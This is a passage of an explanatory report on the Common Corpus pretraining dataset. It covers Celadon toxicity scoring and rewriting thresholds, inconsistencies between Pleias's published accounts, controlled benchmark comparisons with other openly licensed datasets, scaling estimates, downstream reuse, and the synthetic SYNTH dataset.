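Arnett and colleagues used only 15 human-labelled passages to choose a language model and refine its instructions. Claude 3 Haiku scored too harshly and most often declined to answer, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1's scores matched the human labels well, so they used it to label about 2 million passages from 13 heritage collections, which they published as ToxicCommons. The 2026 version of the Common Corpus paper identifies the model as Llama 3.1 8B.

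Most passages scored 0 on every measure of toxicity, so Arnett and colleagues limited these to half of the 640,808 passages they used to train Celadon. In the 2025 version, Langlais and colleagues say they trained Celadon "from scratch" on 2 million samples. In the appendix to the 2026 version, they instead describe it as an adaptation of an existing model, trained on roughly 600,000 samples, which matches Arnett and colleagues' account.

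During training, Celadon's mistakes do not all count equally. The weight of each score *i* is

$$w_i = C \cdot \frac{\log(1+E_i)}{\sum_k \log(1+E_k)}$$

where *C* is the number of possible scores (four) and *E* counts the passages that Celadon wrongly gave that score or wrongly denied it. Scores that cause more errors get more weight, and the logarithm stops the most common one from dominating.

| Dimension | Training passages scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
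|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race and origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Ability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence and abuse | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Arnett and colleagues point out that plain accuracy is misleading, because a classifier that always answered 0 for ability would be right about 98% of the time. Weighted accuracy, which corrects for the rarity of higher scores, is 70–75%. Even weighted accuracy measures agreement with Llama, because Llama also labelled the test passages. If Llama mislabels eighteenth-century irony, Celadon will learn the same mistake and the test will count it as correct.

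Speed is Celadon's clear advantage. On one Nvidia H100 chip it scored 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, while Llama needed 3.4 hours.

### What happens to a toxic text

Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores to decide how to treat a text:

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0–3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| Total of 4–6, or one score of 3 and nothing else | Keep, with a content warning written by Llama |
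| Total of 7 or more | Llama rewrites it without the toxicity |

These thresholds are very lenient. Two dimensions can add up to at most 6, so a text has to score on at least three dimensions before it is rewritten. A call for violence against an ethnic group could get the maximum score for both race and violence and stay in the corpus with a warning. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, uses Celadon with stricter settings, flagging any text with a total of 5 or a score of 2 on one dimension.

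The leniency is deliberate because Arnett and colleagues consider over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction. They reason that public-domain text is scarce and that much of its value is in its historical context. They also expect both Llama and Celadon to be oversensitive at times. A warning keeps the original wording and may help a model learn why a passage is harmful.

The case for stronger filtering is that a model can reproduce the prejudices in its training text. Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove them, as researchers quickly did with one of Meta's Llama models. Cleaning the training text gives protection that is harder to undo.

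But rewriting can mislead readers in a way that deletion doesn't. Llama is instructed to keep the style and tone of the original, and where a passage contains only hatred, it turns the whole text into an argument against that hatred. A researcher who mistook the result for a document from 1850 would get a false picture of what people wrote then. Langlais and colleagues also suggest using Open Culture to train historical language models, which would learn from the same altered texts. Publishing the unaltered texts with Celadon's scores would have let users decide which texts to use, but the dataset has no field for the scores.

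Pleias's accounts also disagree about what it did with harmful text. The November 2024 announcement mentions only removing harmful language. The dataset card says that Pleias removed texts with high Celadon scores "or which contain offensive terms and slurs". That second rule would bring back the banned-word list that Arnett and colleagues had rejected, and could exclude a newspaper report condemning a lynching because it quoted the mob. Stasenko and Langlais's announcement and the 2025 version of the paper say that Pleias either removed harmful text or rewrote it. None of these accounts mentions content warnings or says how many documents Pleias removed or changed.

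### Other differences between the accounts

The descriptions of code filtering also differ. In November 2024, Pleias said it had selected the best-rated files with ArmoRM, a model that scores complexity, style and explanation. In the 2025 version, Langlais and colleagues describe fixed rules taken from the developers of The Stack, plus one of their own that excludes files in which at least 75% of the characters are digits. They don't mention ArmoRM. Pleias may have used both methods, and the additional rules could help explain why Open Code shrank after the November release.

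According to the announcement, Pleias also removed text with little educational content, and AI Alliance compares the method to the one used for FineWeb. The 2025 version describes no such step for the corpus as a whole, but it mentions a "refined" selection of about 1 trillion tokens, which Pleias filtered more heavily for the later stages of training its own models. Pleias may have applied the educational filter mainly to that selection. If it applied the filter to the whole corpus, the filter must have been mild, since the patent office letters remained.

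## How models trained on Common Corpus perform and who else has used it

Pleias has trained three small models only on Common Corpus, with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the 2026 version of their paper, Langlais and colleagues test the two smaller models and conclude that they "perform comparably to other models of their size". Their training runs were modest. The 350-million model took 2,944 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the 1.2-billion model took 23,040, which a cluster of 200 chips could complete in about five days.

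### Pleias's own results

The 2026 version reports scores on three multilingual tests. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses will average 0.5.

- **MultiBLiMP** tests grammar in 101 languages. The model sees two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and passes if it rates the correct one as more probable.
- **XStoryCloze** gives a four-sentence story and two endings, only one of which makes sense.
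- **XCOPA** gives a statement and two possible causes or effects. If the ice on a pond cracked, for instance, the model has to decide whether the skater fell in or bought new skates.

The table shows each model's average over all the languages in a test.

| Model | Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | Story endings (XStoryCloze) | Cause and effect (XCOPA) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Pleias 350M** | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
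| Gemma 3 270M | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| XGLM 564M | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **Pleias 1.2B** | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| *Chance* | *0.50* | *0.50* | *0.50* |

On grammar, "comparable" may understate the results. The 350-million model leads its group with 0.774, and the 1.2-billion model, at 0.797, is level with Google's Gemma 3 1B. The larger Pleias model is especially good at old languages, scoring 0.925 on Latin (Gemma scores 0.730), 0.887 on Ancient Greek (0.758) and 0.997 on Middle French (0.847). The training text is probably the reason, since Common Corpus has 36 billion tokens of Latin. However, the average gives every language equal weight, including Tupinambá, which, judging by the scores, was tested on only nine sentence pairs.

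The other two tests don't support the claim nearly as well. The 350-million-parameter model comes last in its group on both. XCOPA has only 500 questions per language, so a model could reach about 0.54 by luck, and the 350-million model beats that in only four of 13 languages. The 1.2-billion model beats OLMo 1B on both averages, but OLMo's training data is mainly English. On the English stories, OLMo scores 0.704, Gemma 0.698 and the Pleias model 0.617.

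The choice of languages puts Pleias's models at a disadvantage. Both tests leave out French and German, the second and third largest languages in Common Corpus, and include languages such as Swahili that aren't among its top 50. The models might well have done better in French. But the published results show that they learned grammar well and learned much less about how everyday events follow from one another.

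### Training identical models on different datasets

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data, because Gemma, XGLM, BLOOM and OLMo also differ from Pleias's models in size, architecture, tokenizer, training method and amount of text. Those differences can matter a great deal. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models that different teams had trained on C4, a standard web dataset. The model trained on less text scored higher, averaging 0.548 against 0.506.

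In June 2025, Kandpal and colleagues compared their own dataset, the Common Pile, with Common Corpus and several others by training the same model several times and changing only the dataset. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens, then tested on English questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. The model trained on Common Corpus averaged 37.6%, slightly ahead of those trained on two other openly licensed datasets, KL3M (36.2%) and the Open License Corpus (37.3%), but behind those trained on the Pile (39.6%), the Common Pile (40.8%) and FineWeb (43.7%).

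These averages don't match the seven test scores printed beside them, which average 35.7% for Common Corpus. The published averages appear to include an eighth test, probably WinoGrande, which Kandpal and colleagues say they left out. The ranking is the same either way.

A better reason for caution is that Common Corpus is only 48% English. If the model's 28 billion training tokens were drawn from the whole corpus, about half of them were in languages that the tests don't cover. A second is that the comparison was between Common Corpus, which is cleaned but unweighted, and a carefully tuned mixture of sources. Kandpal and colleagues made that mixture, the Comma dataset, by filtering the Common Pile from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8 and then training a small model on each sufficiently large source to see which were useful. They repeated most of the good sources up to six times and used only a quarter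 of the patents.

Nezhurina and colleagues dealt with the language problem by using only the English part of Common Corpus. They also trained longer, on 300 billion tokens, and at four model sizes. The table shows how their largest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did on 11 tests. The last column leaves out MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and CommonsenseQA, for reasons explained below.

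| Training data | Average of 11 tests | Average without MMLU and CommonsenseQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common Corpus (English) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Comma | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.57 | 0.64 |

So removing the other languages did not close the gap. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the English part of Common Corpus as the weakest dataset at every model size, although they also write that MixtureVitae would have ranked last at the smallest size. The biggest differences are on tests of everyday knowledge. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an ordinary scene continues, the Common Corpus model scores 0.45 and the FineWeb-Edu model 0.67. On MMLU, the Common Corpus model scores 0.25, the same as guessing.

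MixtureVitae is a much smaller dataset, with 211 billion tokens. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) report in *MixtureVitae* that it beat every other permissively licensed dataset they tried, including both the whole of Common Corpus and its English part. It also nearly matches FineWeb-Edu, but this does not show that open licences barely reduce quality, because MixtureVitae's rules are looser than Pleias's. It includes government websites on a fair-use argument, and a large amount of text written by language models, much of it questions with worked answers. This text probably explains its lead on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where practice with such questions helps. On the other nine tests, it scores five points below FineWeb-Edu.

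Both sets of experiments come from people with a rival dataset, since several members of Nezhurina's team also worked on MixtureVitae. But the team had no stake in Comma and also found it better than Common Corpus, so that part of the result looks solid.

The mix of sources is the most likely cause. Old books, old newspapers and letters from the patent office make up roughly 70% of the English text in Common Corpus. In the Comma dataset, patents and the collections of mostly old books account for about 6%. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag depends heavily on topics such as hobbies, sports and personal blogs. Newspapers from the 1880s cover these topics badly, and patent office letters don't cover them at all. OCR errors may also contribute. If the mix is the cause, a developer could improve the results considerably by choosing and weighting the sources more carefully. Pleias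 made a more heavily filtered selection for its own models, but neither comparison tested it.

### How large a model could it train?

In both versions of the paper, Langlais and colleagues say that two trillion tokens are enough only for small models. A well-known rule of thumb seems to contradict them. In the 2026 version they note that Alibaba trained its 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount. That optimum is therefore 12 billion tokens, or 20 for each parameter. Applied to Common Corpus, the rule gives

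$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ billion tokens}}{20 \text{ tokens per parameter}} = 100 \text{ billion parameters.}$$

A model of that size is not small. By the same calculation, the English text alone, at 969 billion tokens, would still give a model size of about 48 billion parameters.

However, the rule only covers how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute, and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users would rather train a smaller model on far more tokens, because each answer then costs less. Qwen 3 0.6B, for example, was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Common Corpus would be enough for a model with roughly 33 million parameters, about a tenth the size of Pleias's smallest.

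Both calculations are correct. A developer could sensibly train a 100-billion-parameter model on Common Corpus, but it would compete with models trained on 7 to 18 times as much text. Repeating the text helps only up to a point. Kandpal and colleagues reached two trillion tokens by repeating some sources up to 16 times, and they warn that this much repetition probably brings diminishing returns.

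Their results also give the best available indication of how well a larger model trained on openly licensed text can perform. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, and it averaged 54.7% on 11 tests. Meta's first Llama model of the same size, trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text, averaged 53.4%. Qwen 3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. This is good evidence for Langlais's original claim that developers can train a decent model without unlicensed text, but it comes from a different dataset.

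A shortage of text can't explain Common Corpus's weak scores in the controlled comparisons, because the longest run used 300 billion tokens, less than a third of the corpus's English text.

### Who else has used it

Other developers have mostly used parts of Common Corpus. In the 2025 version of the paper, Langlais and colleagues count seven European language models trained on at least part of it by May 2025. The seven they name are three from Pleias, three from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Salamandra family, and the French model Lucie, so only two outside teams were involved. The table also includes MixtureVitae and *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), two projects whose own papers describe their use of Pleias's data. Its other entries are based on the 2025 version.

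| Project | Purpose | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| Salamandra | Pre-training | French heritage texts |
| Lucie | Pre-training | French heritage texts and some administrative documents |
| GPT-NL | Pre-training dataset | Selected subsets |
| MixtureVitae | Pre-training dataset | YouTube transcripts |
| NeKo (Nvidia) | Correcting errors in text | Scanned texts with OCR corrections |
| FineVideo | Video dataset | 43,000 YouTube videos |
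| MOSEL | Speech dataset | YouTube audio, about half of 1 million hours |
| Circuit tracing (Anthropic) | Interpretability | Text for visualising features |

The French texts were Salamandra's main French source and its second-largest curated source overall. They are a small part of Common Corpus, in which all the French heritage text makes up about a tenth of the tokens. FineVideo used about 2% of the videos in Pleias's YouTube collection. MOSEL used far more of the collection, and other researchers then used MOSEL to train FAMA, a family of speech models. The speech and video projects needed the recordings, which are not in Common Corpus. Pleias gave them a list of two million videos marked CC-BY, but the evidence of ownership behind those labels is weak.

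Anthropic used Common Corpus as a source of text for circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes internally between a question and its answer. Researchers break the model's activity into "features", and they usually work out what a feature represents by looking at passages that activate it strongly. Openly licensed text is convenient for this because researchers can publish the passages. This use is not evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on Common Corpus.

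GPT-NL is the clearest recent case of a developer choosing Common Corpus for legal reasons, since it also tries to build a model without relying on Europe's text-mining exceptions. It also shows the corpus's limits for a smaller language. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* puts the Dutch text in Common Corpus at about 8 billion tokens, "mostly 140 year old content" from the Dutch national library. The number is right, but the description seems too harsh, because Langlais and colleagues list only 2.7 billion tokens of old Dutch books and periodicals in the 2026 version of their paper, a third of the total. Much of the rest is probably EU law, which is modern but very different from spoken Dutch.

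In his December 2025 slides, Langlais adds Parakeet, Nvidia's speech recognition model, to the list of users. He also says Pleias's open tools were instrumental in two other projects: Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, and an initiative at Harvard, presumably the university library's programme to release its public-domain books as training data. That claim covers only the tools, so neither project should count as a user of the dataset. Langlais doesn't name the tools. Harvard may have used OCRoscope for scanned books, and Apertus may have used the Celadon classifier because it is multilingual, but these are guesses.

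No outside developer on these lists has built a model for general use from Common Corpus alone. The only outsiders who trained on it alone were the researchers comparing datasets. This fits the evidence that Common Corpus is weak as a language model's only training data. It is still a good source of French books, European law and openly licensed speech, which are hard to get elsewhere.

### Downloads, disappointment and SYNTH

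Langlais says Common Corpus had more than 700,000 downloads by December 2025, and he ranks it among the most popular pre-training datasets, alongside FineWeb and C4. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one team may download the same files many times and never train a model. Langlais acknowledges that Pleias doesn't know the full extent of reuse.

The 2025 version of the paper cites a French presidency document that presented Common Corpus as one of the main achievements of the Paris AI summit that February. Ten months later, Langlais showed the download figures, then the slide that reads "Most people don't care (even regulators)". He had expected legal pressure to make documented data valuable, but companies that trained on undocumented text were still ahead, and evidently few customers or officials had asked them to change.

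The rest of the talk is about another reason to want open data. Pleias had just released SYNTH, a dataset of about 100 billion tokens written by language models. Nearly all of its factual content comes from some 50,000 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors have marked as vital, so each article yields about two million tokens on average. Pleias uses a model to turn a passage into questions that the passage could answer, then matches each question with further texts to connect related facts. The dataset therefore repeats the same knowledge in many forms, which helps a new model trained on it retain that knowledge.

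Langlais reports that Baguettotron, a model with roughly 300 million parameters trained on SYNTH, scored above chance on MMLU after fewer than 10 billion tokens. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on the English part of Common Corpus was still at chance after 300 billion. Some of this difference must come from the format of the training text, because SYNTH is full of questions and answers, and Nezhurina and colleagues found that MMLU scores are especially sensitive to training text of that type.

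If a developer can expand a small source almost without limit, its size matters less than its accuracy, documentation and links to other sources. Langlais therefore thinks the change favours open data such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, which are small compared with a web crawl but are reliable and open for anyone to build on. He also argues that synthetic text is easier to publish, because a well-designed process produces text with no human author and therefore no copyright. Kandpal and colleagues consider the copyright question unsettled. Pleias is now using the same method in healthcare, transport, insurance and education, where the available documents are informative but scarce or restricted.
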